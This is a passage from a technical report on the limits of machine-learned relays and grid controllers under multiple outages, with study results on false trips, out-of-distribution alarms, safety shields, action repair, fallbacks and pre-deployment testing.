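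Offline training tends to overrate actions that are rare in the archive. To counter this, the researchers used conservative Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value $Q(s,a)$ of each action $a$ in situation $s$ and adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-Q(s,a_{\text{data}})\Big].$$

Here $a_{\text{data}}$ is the action recorded in the archive, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly training pushes down the value of the alternatives.

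The test used 225 new episodes and counted only the first trip in each. The default version of the network chose the correct line first in 210 of the 214 episodes with a fault, or 98.13%. Half of these correct trips came within about 0.1 milliseconds of the fault. The other 11 episodes contained switching or another disturbance that required no trip, but the network tripped a line in eight of them. Because there were so few of these episodes, the 95% confidence interval for the false-trip rate is wide, from 43.44% to 90.25%. Even the lower end would be unacceptable on a real grid.

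The same network had a false-positive rate of only 2.05% per time step. About three-quarters of the time steps used to calculate this rate come from the part of the fault episodes before the fault began, when the grid was running normally and the network never tripped. Within the 11 disturbance episodes, the published figures imply a rate of about 8%. The network was still right to wait at most of those time steps, but a single wrong trip disconnects the line, and waiting correctly afterwards doesn't reconnect it.

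| Version | F1 score per time step | Correct line first, 214 faults | Tripped without a fault, 11 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default ($\alpha=0.5$) | 0.964 | 98.13% | 8 |
| $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.974 | 92.06% | 6 |
| $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.902 | 93.46% | 4 |
| Default with more weight on future rewards | 0.970 | 98.60% | 6 |

The F1 score combines missed faults and false alarms into one number, with 1 as the best value. The version with the highest F1 opened the wrong line in 15 fault episodes, while the default did so in one. The version with the fewest false trips also failed to trip in 13 fault episodes, so it may have had fewer false trips only because it tripped less often overall.

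To discourage false trips, the reward subtracted 100 points for a wrong trip and added 5 for a correct one, but changing the penalty to 10 or 200 left every prediction the same. The penalty was never applied because the training data contained no examples of a trip before an event or during a harmless disturbance. Only 154 of the 4,507 episodes had no fault, so there were also few examples where waiting was the right response to an event. Adding more harmless disturbances to the archive, along with examples of wrong trips during them, might fix much of this. The researchers trained each version only once and did not compare any of them with a conventional relay.

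### When conditions or locations change

*EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) includes a conventional rule and covers four simulated grids between 20 and 345 kilovolts. In its fault-detection task, a model uses a 50-millisecond window of voltages and currents to detect whether a fault is present. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fault windows and the share of fault-free windows classified correctly, so a model that labels every window a fault scores 0.5.

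The conventional rule compares the largest phase current with a single threshold. It scored 0.916 on a small grid with double lines, under operating conditions and fault parameters that differed from those in training. The learned model that had done best in validation, a random forest that averages the outputs of many decision trees, scored 0.499 and classified nearly every window as a fault. Its inputs were summary figures such as the mean and peak of each signal, so a general change in signal levels may have caused these errors, though the researchers did not test this. On a 39-bus grid, the threshold rule scored only slightly higher than the learned model, 0.914 to 0.886.

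Deep neural networks that work directly on the waveforms often did far better. Under the same kind of shift, they scored about 0.99 on the double-line grid with measurements from both ends of the line, and about 0.99 throughout on a second grid. The results therefore don't show that thresholds are better in general. Choosing between models may be a larger danger, because validation on familiar data selected a random forest in eight of the twelve fault-detection tests, and several of those forests then failed under the new conditions.

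A detector trained at one relay can also fail at another relay on the same grid. In *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection*, Nadayil Kizhakkethil, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026) trained a simple neural network at each of eight relay locations on a 110-kilovolt grid, then tested every network at all eight.

| Measure | At the training relay | At other relays |
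|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.088 | 0.341 |
| False-negative rate (missed faults) | 0.399 | 0.318 |
| F1 score | 0.730 | 0.734 |

False positives almost quadrupled, but F1 barely moved. The formula explains why:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of detected faults, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of missed faults. About 68% of the windows contained a fault. Per 1,000 windows, moving the network therefore added about 81 false alarms and removed about 55 missed faults, which nearly cancel out in F1. A real relay spends almost all its time without a fault, so the extra false alarms would far outnumber the extra detections.

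The errors also depended on location. Networks trained at the middle bus misclassified 67% of the fault-free windows at the outer buses as faults. The false-alarm rate for the worst pair of locations in each training run averaged 91%. Between relays at the same bus, the rate was only 9.6%.

The researchers deliberately used a basic network, and it missed 40% of fault windows even at the relay it was trained on. Its task was to detect a fault anywhere on the grid, not to decide whether to open a particular line. A utility could also train one network per relay, much as engineers already calculate separate settings for each one. But line outages change the voltages and currents that a fixed relay measures, so a severe N-k event might affect the network much as moving the relay would. The researchers did not test this.

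### Missed faults at the same false-trip rate

Many studies rate detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen window with a fault gets a higher score than a randomly chosen window without one. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026), in *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems*, show how little this can reveal about a relay. They used PROTECT-90, a public set of 9,022 simulated short circuits on a 90-kilovolt double line, with measurements from eight relay locations. For each detector, they chose the threshold $\tau$ that missed the fewest faults while keeping false trips to one window in 1,000:

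$$\tau^*=\arg\min_\tau\;\text{missed}(\tau)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{false}(\tau)\le 0.001.$$

| Detector | AUC | Missed windows, established fault | Missed windows, start of fault | Episodes with a false trip after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.99999 | 0.007% | 2.1% | 11.3% |
| Convolutional neural network | 0.99970 | 0.008% | 10.8% | 12.7% |
| Logistic regression | 0.99931 | 1.99% | 29.3% | 16.8% |
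| Simple current reference | 0.96966 | 38.29% | 99.97% | 19.1% |

The AUCs of the three learned detectors differ by at most 0.0007, but during an established fault the worst detector misses about 280 times as many windows as the best. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, including many that would cause far too many false trips, while a relay uses only one.

The best learned detectors also far outperformed the current-based reference, which measures imbalance between the three phases. The reference missed 98.6% of windows in three-phase faults, which are balanced, but only 7.4% in faults between one phase and earth. A real relay would combine several measurements, so this comparison probably overstates the advantage of learning over conventional protection.

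PROTECT-90 also contains some evidence about damaged grids. Two of the four line sections and one of the two outside power sources could each be disconnected before the fault, giving eight combinations. Across these, the boosted trees' missed share ranged only from 0.001% to 0.017%. The detector therefore coped well with prior outages, but all eight combinations were available for training. Leaving some out of training would have tested it on unmodelled contingencies.

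### How a false trip adds to an N-k event

Most false trips in that assessment came after the fault had cleared, probably because the voltages and currents had not yet settled. The false-trip rate was only 0.12% to 0.16% per window, but an episode contains several hundred overlapping windows, so between 11% and 19% of episodes had at least one false trip. A stricter threshold, set to allow one false trip in 10,000 windows, reduced the share of episodes in which the boosted trees tripped falsely from 11.3% to 1.6%, but raised their missed windows from 0.007% to 0.195%.

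A false trip is particularly harmful just after a real fault. In the first invented city, three 60 MW lines serve a demand of 110 MW. One line fails and its relay correctly disconnects it, leaving 55 MW on each of the others, which the grid can survive. If a relay then falsely trips a second line in response to the disturbance, the fault becomes an N-2 event and the voltage collapses, because the last line can deliver at most 100 MW.

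A disturbance usually reaches many relays at once. If 20 relays each have an independent 1% chance of tripping wrongly, the chance that at least one does is $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. Relays that run copies of the same neural network may make the same mistake together and disconnect several healthy lines. A backup relay running the same neural network would also offer little protection against a fault that the primary relay misses. When a primary relay misses a fault, more distant relays often have to clear it, and they disconnect healthy equipment in the process.

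Conventional equipment can react badly to disturbances too. Slane and Mate describe a 2016 wildfire in California that caused a series of line faults. Relays cleared each fault within about 70 milliseconds, but many solar inverters stopped supplying power, and at one point the grid lost nearly 1,200 MW.

According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS*, protection errors have worsened most cascading blackouts, and unnecessary trips are by far the most commonly reported kind. WECC, the reliability organisation for western North America, counted 53 misoperations and 1,223 protection operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%. This rate isn't comparable with eight false trips in 11 disturbances, because it leaves out disturbances in which relays correctly did nothing. A fair comparison would run conventional relays on the same 11 disturbances.

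### Uses that leave the trip to a conventional relay

An approximate answer can still be useful when it doesn't directly open a breaker, as in fault location. After training on the grid where they were tested, the networks in EvEMTBench used measurements from both ends of a line to locate faults to within about 8% to 14% of its length on the three higher-voltage grids. That is 4 to 7 kilometres on a 50-kilometre line, which is accurate enough to help a repair crew decide where to start but too coarse for a relay that must tell whether a fault lies just inside or just beyond the end of its line. On the medium-voltage grid, the error was about 26%, not much better than always guessing the average position.

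Mistakes are also tolerable in alarms and in sorting recordings. In *Fault Inception Detection in Real-World Disturbance Data for Power System Protection*, Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues (2026) applied an untrained, rule-based detector to 12,053 real recordings from the French grid. In a sample of 300 that people reviewed, it found 96.6% of the faults but had a false-alarm rate of 24%, mostly because of switching and other events that looked like faults. This would be useful to an engineer searching thousands of recordings, but a relay with the same error rates would be dangerous. The result also suggests that real disturbances can be hard for a learned detector trained only on clean simulations.

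A learned model could also adjust the settings of conventional relays. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) describes schemes that change the time multiplier of overcurrent relays, the $T$ in the formula above, as conditions change. After an outage, a model could propose new values, and a fault simulation could test them before they took effect. A bad value that passed the test wouldn't trip anything immediately, but it could go unnoticed until the next fault. During a rapid series of faults, there may be no time to run the test.

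Operators might use a learned model to identify which relay has probably failed, or which line a slower backup relay should treat as possibly faulted. Once the model's output can block or trigger a trip, however, it is part of the protection. A learned veto may prevent false trips but can also block necessary ones. Adding a learned trip signal to a conventional relay may clear faults the relay would miss, but can also cause false trips.

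### What the data leave out

*A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2025) covers 119 studies and finds high accuracy on simulated data but too little validation under real conditions. *PROTECT-90* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a simulated dataset of the same name, reports that only 3.4% of those studies released their data or used public data. Real examples are hard to collect because faults are uncommon, measurements can be limited and creating faults on purpose is generally impractical, according to *DER-Fault* (2026), another simulated dataset.

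Among the four recent studies, only 11 test episodes directly test whether a learned relay trips during a harmless disturbance. PROTECT-90 has no episodes without a fault. The cross-relay study and the fault-detection task in EvEMTBench both exclude switching events, so their false-positive rates come only from the periods before and after faults. EvEMTBench includes switching in a separate task, where models classify events by type and score between 0.64 and 0.78, but that task doesn't count false trips.

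Evidence on simultaneous faults is even weaker. Each PROTECT-90 episode contains a single short circuit, and none of the four studies reports results for two faults at once. The studies also share several authors and rely on simulations from the same software, so they may miss the same problems. Their recordings are fixed in advance, so a wrong trip never changes the currents at the other relays. Researchers can therefore use these tests to count false trips, but not to identify which ones would start a cascade.

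## Can a learned action be checked, repaired or replaced before it takes effect?

A learned action can usually be checked, repaired or replaced before it takes effect, provided that the checking software has the right model of the grid, a safe action exists and there is enough time. Checks and repairs can correct many ordinary prediction errors. After several simultaneous faults, any of these conditions may fail, and the outcome then depends mostly on the simpler controller or rule that takes over as a fallback.

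In the invented city with a demand of 100 MW, two of the three 40 MW lines fail, and a learned policy proposes to start the 20 MW generator and shed 25 MW. This would put 55 MW on the last line. An alarm might go off because the policy never trained on a double outage. A simulation of the proposal would reveal the 15 MW overload. A repair step could then raise the shedding to 40 MW, and if the repair failed, a fallback would take over.

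### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

One way to build an alarm is to train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same task and measure how much their outputs differ. Training makes the outputs similar on familiar cases, but they can still differ on unfamiliar ones.

Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, applied this to a policy that controls generators, batteries and voltage equipment in local distribution grids. Each network in the ensemble predicts a range of future rewards for the proposed action, with some of its connections switched off at random to add variety. The program collects $B$ such predictions $P_b$, combines them into an average prediction $P_\star$, and calculates

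$$\text{disagreement}=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}W_2(P_b,P_\star)^2,$$

where $W_2$ is a distance between probability distributions. Above a threshold, an optimisation solver chooses the action instead. To set the threshold, Zhang collected cases in which the policy did much worse than a reference controller, then chose a value that would miss only a given share of them, such as 10%.

A distance measure compares the new case with the training data directly. A nearest-neighbour alarm uses the distance to the closest training cases. The Mahalanobis distance,

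$$d(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)},$$

is the distance from the average case $\mu$, adjusted through the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for how the measurements normally vary together.

On a 907-bus grid, ensemble disagreement and distance measures both separated unfamiliar cases from familiar ones very well, with AUCs of about 0.97 to 0.99. Ensemble disagreement was much better at identifying the harmful cases. Its score had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the reward lost, compared with between −0.16 and −0.22 for the distance measures. A distance alarm can therefore correctly flag a situation as new without indicating whether the policy will handle it badly.

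*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) warns against treating a classifier's uncertainty as a sign that the input comes from a new distribution. That uncertainty shows whether the classifier is unsure which familiar label to assign. For a grid controller, predicting harm is more useful than detecting novelty, so Zhang's ensemble looks like the better choice, although none of the test scenarios removed a line. They covered load surges, lost solar output, unfamiliar weather and demand data, and noisy or falsified measurements.

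Conformal methods turn any such score into an alarm with a known false-alarm rate. They compare the new score $s$ with the scores $s_i$ of $n$ familiar cases held back from training:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}.$$

With 99 familiar cases, an alarm set at $p\le0.05$ sounds when the new score is among the five highest of the 100 scores. If the new case is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, the alarm sounds at most 5% of the time. This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar cases, but not the number of dangerous cases the alarm misses. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a drastic change in the data that leaves the $p$-values as evenly spread as before, so tests based on them can't detect it.

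The same assumption can fail when a threshold decides which safety checks to skip. Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, used a quick linear formula to estimate line loadings after each single outage, and skipped the full AC power flow for outages with low scores. The threshold was meant to limit the share of skipped outages that would overload a line to 15%. When the grid was more heavily stressed than in the calibration data, that share reached 50% to 86% on two of the three test grids. On the 1,354-bus grid, the formula predicted no overload for 97% of a group of outages that all caused one, so no threshold could have separated them from the harmless ones.

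Manoharan's remedy is to run the full power flow on a random sample of outages at the current operating point, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the formula's accuracy. If none of 19 randomly chosen outages overloads a line, the true share of outages that would do so is below 15% with 95% confidence, because $0.85^{19}\approx0.046$. The method stayed within its limit on all three grids and avoided 29% to 75% of the full power flows.

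A 15% limit is loose, though. By the same arithmetic, a limit of 1% would take 299 clean checks, more than the 118-bus grid has branches, so an operator could check every outage instead. The method also covers only thermal overloads after single outages.

### New combinations of familiar faults

A policy may have been trained on the loss of line A and on the loss of line B, but never on the loss of both at once. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) calls this a compositional shift, where every attribute appeared in training but the combination did not. Alarms can miss it because each part of the situation looks normal.

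Suppose a nearest-neighbour alarm receives 200 demand measurements and the status of each line, all scaled to a standard deviation of one. If the demands vary independently, two ordinary days are about $\sqrt{2\times200}=20$ units apart. If each line is out in 5% of the training cases, one extra outage changes one scaled input by about 4.6 units. The distance to a day with only one line out is then

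$$\sqrt{20^2+4.6^2}\approx20.5.$$

Distances between ordinary days already vary by about one unit, so the second outage disappears in the normal variation in demand.

An ensemble can miss the combination for a different reason. The network in an earlier example, trained only on cases with zero or one failed line, shed no load after two lines failed. Five networks trained the same way could easily all make this mistake, and their disagreement would then be zero.

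Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe a similar weakness in image recognition. Detectors that summarise a whole image tend to rely on a few prominent features, while detectors that judge small patches separately can't tell whether the patches belong together. They add a score for how well the parts fit together. On a grid, a power flow calculation can provide this check because it computes the joint effect of both outages.

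In the invented city, a learned alarm that also received line flows would detect the double outage, because 100 MW on a 40 MW line is unlike anything in training, but an ordinary overload alarm would detect it too. Learned alarms would be most useful when current measurements still look acceptable but the policy's next action is wrong, which is also when new combinations of faults are hardest to detect.

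### Simulating the action first

A shield, or guard, simulates each proposed action and blocks it if the result would break a limit. It works the same way whether or not the situation is familiar. Some shields look further ahead. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes one that calculates which states a system could reach over a short period and hands control to a safety controller if any of them is dangerous.

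*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* tests a simpler version in Grid2Op. Its shield simulates one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98% of its rating, the shield blocks the action and the controller does nothing for that step. The table shows averages over 20 episodes with a forced line outage on a 14-substation grid.

| Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Peak line loading | Vetoes per episode |
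|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the first policy's survival time, but lines still reached 114% of their ratings on average. A veto only blocks the proposed action. Doing nothing after an outage can also overload a line, and this shield had no better action to substitute.

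The two-level policy, which chooses from a short list of switching actions, triggered a veto only once every four episodes, so most of its advantage came from proposing better actions. On a larger grid, where the study forced no outages, the ordinary policy survived all 200 steps without a shield and peaked at 88%, close to the full system's 87%.

Guards can also block bad proposals from language models. In *FLARE*, Subrahmanyam and Choudhary (2026) asked five models to restore supply in simulated distribution grids after a fault. Before the program closed a switch, a guard checked that doing so would not create a loop or energise the fault, then ran an AC power flow to check voltages and loadings. Over 78,750 episodes, the guard rejected 15,706 actions. Replaying them without the guard showed that 15,142 (96.4%) would have caused a physical violation, most often an overload. The other rejections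 were unnecessary, and no unsafe action got through.

However, this guard always checked the true state of the simulated grid, information a real guard would lack, whereas the models received incomplete and sometimes wrong reports. Every case also had a feasible solution, and only 10.9% of the main cases involved concurrent faults.

Blocking bad actions doesn't restore supply either. Each episode's score runs from 0 (matching the best known plan) to 1 (no better than taking no action). Each model matched the best plan in at least half of its episodes, but scored at least 0.81 in its worst 5%. With noisy reports, the best language model averaged 0.089, worse than a conventional restoration method (0.054) and a greedy rule (0.060).

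### Repairing the action

The simplest repair is projection, which moves a proposed action to the nearest feasible one, as in the dispatch benchmark described earlier. If the controls include load shedding, the calculation needs weights for the different kinds of change, because otherwise disconnecting a megawatt of load counts the same as adding a megawatt of generation.

In the invented city, projection keeps the generator at 20 MW and raises the shedding from 25 to 40 MW, which is also the best answer. But if the policy had proposed leaving the generator off and shedding 70 MW, the line would carry only 30 MW. Projection would leave that proposal unchanged because it is feasible, and customers using 30 MW would lose power unnecessarily.

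Projection also requires solving another problem about as complex as OPF, as Chehade and Zhu (2026) point out in *Loop-OPF*. That problem is easy to solve with the linear DC equations but considerably harder with the AC equations.

Afrin and Ardakanian (2026), in *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction*, avoid a full optimisation. Their filter runs an ordinary power flow with the proposed settings and uses the violations it finds to improve them:

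1. Clip the generator outputs and voltage settings to their allowed ranges.
2. Run a full AC power flow. If it does not converge, report failure.
3. Check every operating limit. If they all hold, return the settings.
4. Otherwise, calculate a violation score and its gradient, and adjust the settings.
5. Repeat until the settings pass or the filter has used 40 power flows, then report failure.

The violation score is

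$$\psi=\lVert[r]_+\rVert_2,$$

where $r$ lists how far each quantity is above or below its limit and $[\cdot]_+$ sets the negative entries, which are the limits that hold, to zero. The gradient shows how the score would change with each setting $u$:

$$\nabla\psi=-aJ^{-1}F_u+b.$$

$J$ is the Jacobian from Newton's method, and $F_u$ describes how the settings affect the power balance. The term $a$ is the effect of the calculated voltages on the score, and $b$ is the direct effect of the settings. The filter can compute all of this at the solution it already has, without another power flow. It then changes the settings by

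$$\Delta u=-\frac{\psi}{\lVert S\nabla\psi\rVert^2}S^2\nabla\psi,$$

where $S$ puts megawatts and voltages on a comparable scale. If the score changed in a straight line, one such step would bring it to zero. In the invented city, the score is 15 and falls by one for each extra megawatt shed, so a single step would add the missing 15 MW.

Afrin and Ardakanian trained three models on a 14-bus grid, with each load within 10% of its normal value, then tested them on 1,000 cases per scenario. The table shows the hard feasibility rate.

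| Scenario | DeepOPF | PINN | FSNet | All three after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar loads | 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Extreme weather | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Light load | 0% | 0% | 94.6% | 100% |
| Load moved between areas | 50.9% | 7.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Heavy load | 79.2% | 0% | 99.9% | 100% |

With correction, the models averaged 64 to 70 milliseconds per case, compared with 220 for the conventional solver. That solver time is slow for a 14-bus grid, since Kim and Wright's method handled far larger grids in less than half a second. The filter does not account for cost, but the corrected settings cost only 1% to 10% more than the best of five solver runs from different starting points.

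The conventional solver found a feasible answer in every case, so the study does not test infeasible grids. It also does not test changes in layout. The filter can adjust generators and voltages but cannot shed load, so it would have to report failure whenever serving the full demand is impossible. Even when a feasible setting exists, the filter is not guaranteed to find it. Afrin and Ardakanian leave the choice of fallback for these cases to future work.

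### Putting the learning inside the solver

Loop-OPF avoids a separate repair step by building the network out of solver iterations. It repeatedly updates a dispatch $p$ and a set of prices $\nu$ on the line limits. The price update is

$$\nu^{k+1}=\left[\nu^k+D_\sigma(Hp^k-g)\right]_+,$$

where $Hp^k-g$ is the amount by which each flow exceeds its limit and $D_\sigma$ contains the step sizes. The price of an overloaded line rises, and the next dispatch update moves generation to relieve it. Another price does the same for the balance between generation and demand. In the tests, training set only two numbers per grid, which control the overall step size and the balance between price and dispatch updates.

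After an outage, the program replaces $H$ and the limits with those of the new network, so the model needs no retraining. If the DC-OPF problem is feasible and the updates converge, the answer is optimal. Chehade and Zhu tested grids of 300 to 9,241 buses with single line or generator outages that were absent from training. The worst overload in each case averaged at most 1.6% of the line's rating, compared with up to 17.6% for two learned models that also received the new layout.

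These results mostly show the value of using a solver. Training the step sizes roughly halved the number of iterations on the three congested grids. The 300-bus grid still needed about 2,000 iterations to reach its final accuracy, which took 3 to 4 seconds at 1.55 to 1.95 milliseconds per iteration. The tests do not compare this time with that of a conventional solver. An operator can stop Loop-OPF early and use its current dispatch, but that dispatch may still overload lines or leave generation and demand out of balance.

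The optimality guarantee does not hold when no feasible solution exists. If the invented city must serve all 100 MW, either a line limit or the power balance remains violated, so at least one price keeps changing and the calculation never converges. Letting Loop-OPF shed load at a specified cost would fix this, but it would also make Loop-OPF an elastic solver with learned step sizes.

### When the checks fail

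A shield with the wrong network layout can approve an unsafe action. Suppose a communication fault leaves one of the city's two failed lines marked as in service. The shield's simulation splits the 55 MW into 27.5 MW on each of two lines, so the shield approves the policy's proposal. All 55 MW then flows over the only line still in service, and its relay trips. An elastic solver with the same data would do worse, because it would start the generator and shed nothing, leaving 80 MW on the line. Comparing predicted flows with measured ones before acting could expose the error, because the line would be carrying 100 MW instead of the predicted 50 MW.

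If no available action satisfies every limit, a strict shield can block the action that would reduce the damage. With a long enough relay delay, the learned policy in the earlier example kept power on in half the city by shedding 25 MW twice. A strict one-step shield would block the first cut because the line would still be over its limit at 55 MW, so the line would stay at 100 MW. A better shield would allow any action that reduces the violation compared with doing nothing.

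The simulation used to check an action sometimes gives no usable result. Shamseldein (2026), in *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, tested a learned frequency controller on a 140-bus model of the northeastern North American grid. The AC power flow diverged in 19 of 20 line-trip cases. Shamseldein attributes this to the grid model and the solver, not the controller. Rejecting any action whose simulation diverges is cautious, but Newton's method can fail even when a good solution exists. After a severe fault, this rule might reject every proposed action, including the right one.

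A check can also pass a dangerous action if its model leaves out the danger. Shamseldein's controller first estimates line flows, then simulates frequency for one second with all the generators merged into a single machine. The frequency check is very fast, but it cannot detect groups of generators swinging against each other.

A reliable check is useless if it finishes too late. Suppose a relay will trip in 2.5 seconds and the fallback needs 2 seconds. The policy, simulation and repair then have half a second in total before the fallback must start. Starting the fallback at the same time as the policy avoids this problem but uses more computing. If the fallback always meets the deadline, though, there is much less reason to use a faster learned policy.

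### Choosing a fallback

The table shows how four fallbacks would perform in the invented city after the double outage, if the learned action fails its check.

| Fallback | Typical time to act | Load served in the end | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the last action | None | 0 MW | The old settings may not suit the damaged grid |
| Staged rule, shedding 25 MW at a time | Under a second to several seconds | 50 MW if two stages finish in time | Cuts are coarse and may suit the wrong kind of emergency |
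| Elastic solver | Seconds to minutes | 60 MW if it finishes in time | Needs a correct grid model |
| Operator | Minutes | 0 MW unless the relay allows minutes | Too slow for many emergencies |

Holding the last action is sensible when the software has failed but the grid is healthy, as in ERCOT's procedure for dispatch failures. After multiple outages, it is probably the worst choice, and a shield that replaces a vetoed action with no action has the same effect.

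An elastic solver gives the best result if it has time and good data. Zhang's fallback is a related solver that plans one time step ahead but cannot relax its limits, so a severe fault could leave it with no feasible solution. In the unfamiliar scenarios, the fallback took over in 75.8% of episodes and removed 94.0% of the policy's excess constraint cost in the critical cases. With a less cautious threshold, it took over in 61.5% and removed 88.0%. The handover clearly helped, but the solver took over in most episodes at both thresholds. If falsified measurements trigger the alarm, a solver that reads the same measurements may not help at all.

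Frequent handovers may also mean that the learned policy suits only a narrow range of conditions. Shamseldein's controller fell back to conventional frequency control about 1% of the time under its main test conditions. When the grid had more inertia, which normally makes frequency easier to control, the fallback rate rose to 99.9%, even though the training data nominally covered that level. The simulator balanced generation and demand at every step, which kept frequency near normal under either controller, so the test cannot show whether the fallback prevented any harm.

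For events that last seconds, a staged rule is the most practical choice because it needs neither an optimisation nor a complete grid model. It could disconnect the first customers while an elastic solver works out which ones to reconnect. The rule still has to respond to the right symptom, as the Iberian blackout showed.

Operators are too slow to be the only fallback, but they can do things that automatic fallbacks usually can't, such as phoning a substation to find out whether a line is really in service. They need time to do this, and they need the software to report which check failed instead of silently replacing the action.

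## How should these failures be tested before deployment?

A good test runs the learned controller and the methods it is compared with on the same faults, simulates what the relays do after each action, and measures how much load still has power at the end. It also includes the cases that no solver can solve, which many published studies leave out even though the argument for learned controllers rests largely on them.

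### Writing down the operating conditions

The developer should first state the conditions in which the controller is meant to work. These are the range of demand and renewable output, the grid layouts, the age and accuracy of the data, the permitted actions and the deadline. For one of the invented cities, the developer might write "demand of 60 to 110 MW, at most one line out, line status no more than two seconds old". The test can then measure how performance changes as the grid moves further from those conditions. The developer should set the pass marks in the same document, including the fastest acceptable decline in performance.

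The developer should also keep some combinations of faults out of training entirely. If the loss of lines A and B appears in the training data at 9 a.m. demand and in the test at 10 a.m. demand, the test is weak evidence of how the controller handles unfamiliar faults.

### Building the fault set

A test before deployment can run for days, so checking every double outage is often practical. The standard 118-bus grid has 186 lines and transformers, which form 17,205 pairs. At 20 milliseconds per power flow, one processor can check every pair at one level of demand in less than six minutes. Checking all 1.06 million triples would take about six hours. The 18.8 million pairs in Donti and colleagues' grid would take more than four days at that speed, though many processors can share the work.

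Most random pairs are harmless because the two components are far apart. The test should therefore also include outages with a common cause, such as every line in a wildfire's path, everything connected to one substation, or all the power stations on one gas pipeline. It should add relay failures to these outages. For each fault, the simulator can make a nearby relay disconnect a healthy line or fail to trip. The 4.3% misoperation rate in western North America is a reasonable starting probability, though the rate during a severe event may be higher.

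Testing how a controller handles wrong topology data requires two copies of the grid model. The simulator uses the correct copy, while the controller receives one that lists a failed line as in service. The solver it is compared with has to receive the same wrong copy, or the comparison is unfair.

### Screening N-k outages

With three or more outages on a large grid, nobody can simulate every combination, so testers need a way to find the ones that matter. The method of Christianson and colleagues checks whether a dispatch would overload any line after any outage on a list. If $x$ is generation minus demand at each bus, the DC equations give the line flows after outage $c$ as $H_cx$, and the dispatch is safe if

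$$\underline f\le H_cx\le\overline f\qquad\text{for every } c \text{ on the list.}$$

Each of these limits has the form $a_j^\top x\le b_j$, so together they enclose a convex region, one with no dents or holes. The researchers trained an input-convex neural network to approximate that region. Its weights between successive layers cannot be negative, which makes its output $f(x)$ a convex function, and it classifies a dispatch as safe when $f(x)\le0$. To find out whether it ever accepts an unsafe dispatch, a solver computes, for each limit,

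$$z_j=\max_x\;a_j^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x)\le0.$$

This problem is convex, so the solver can find the true maximum. If every $z_j$ is at most $b_j$, the network misses no unsafe dispatch. Otherwise the program calculates $r=\max_j z_j/b_j$ and replaces $f(x)$ with $f(rx)$, which shrinks the accepted region until it fits.

In the first invented city, whose lines are rated at 60 MW, a dispatch survives any double outage only if demand is at most 60 MW. If the network accepts anything up to 66 MW, then $r=1.1$, and the corrected network accepts only up to 60 MW. With many buses, this correction can remove most of the region. In 26 dimensions, shrinking by a factor of 1.1 removes about 92% of the volume. Christianson and colleagues therefore included the shrinking in training, so that the network learns a region that needs little correction.

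On a 39-bus grid with double outages, the finished network missed no unsafe dispatch and wrongly flagged 2% to 5% of safe ones. It was 10 to 20 times faster than direct checking. A tester could use it to set aside dispatches that are safe for every outage on the list and simulate the rest.

The guarantee covers only line limits in the DC approximation, not voltage, and only the outages on the list. The researchers had excluded all outages that split the grid, and those that caused overloads more than 90% of the time, because they thought these should be handled separately. A test of emergency controllers would have to include the excluded outages.

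Mai, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies*, use a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, to propose severe combinations of outages for the grid's current state. They first train a network on the intact grid and single outages to estimate how severe an outage will be. They use this network to pick combinations that are likely to be severe from a large random sample, then calculate their actual severity with an AC power flow. They train the diffusion model on the results.

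If each proposal has a probability $p$ of being severe, the chance that $B$ independent proposals contain no severe outage is

$$(1-p)^B.$$

If $p$ is at least 5%, running 90 power flows brings the chance of finding no severe combination below 1%. This guarantee is much weaker than "no dangerous outage missed", because finding one severe combination out of hundreds satisfies it. It also relies on an estimate of $p$ from earlier operating states, which may not hold during a storm.

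The paper's stronger coverage theorem does not hold as stated. It implies that, with enough samples, nearly all proposals would come from the most severe few percent of outages. But a generator that reproduced the true distribution perfectly would draw only 5% of its samples from the most severe 5%, and the proof omits this factor.

The measured results are still useful. On the 118-bus grid, with 2 to 15 components out, the 200 proposals had an average severity of about 310, compared with about 130 for random sampling. Severity is the largest change in any line's flow plus the largest voltage deviation. The flow term is apparently in megawatts, so a voltage deviation of 0.1 per unit barely changes the score. The averages also exclude cases in which the power flow failed to converge, even though Mai and colleagues give such cases the highest severity in training. These cases made up 14% of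 the generated outages on that grid.

Both methods look for outages that are dangerous before anyone responds. A poor response can also make a mild outage severe, so the fault set should include a random sample and faults found by searching for cases where the policy being tested fails.

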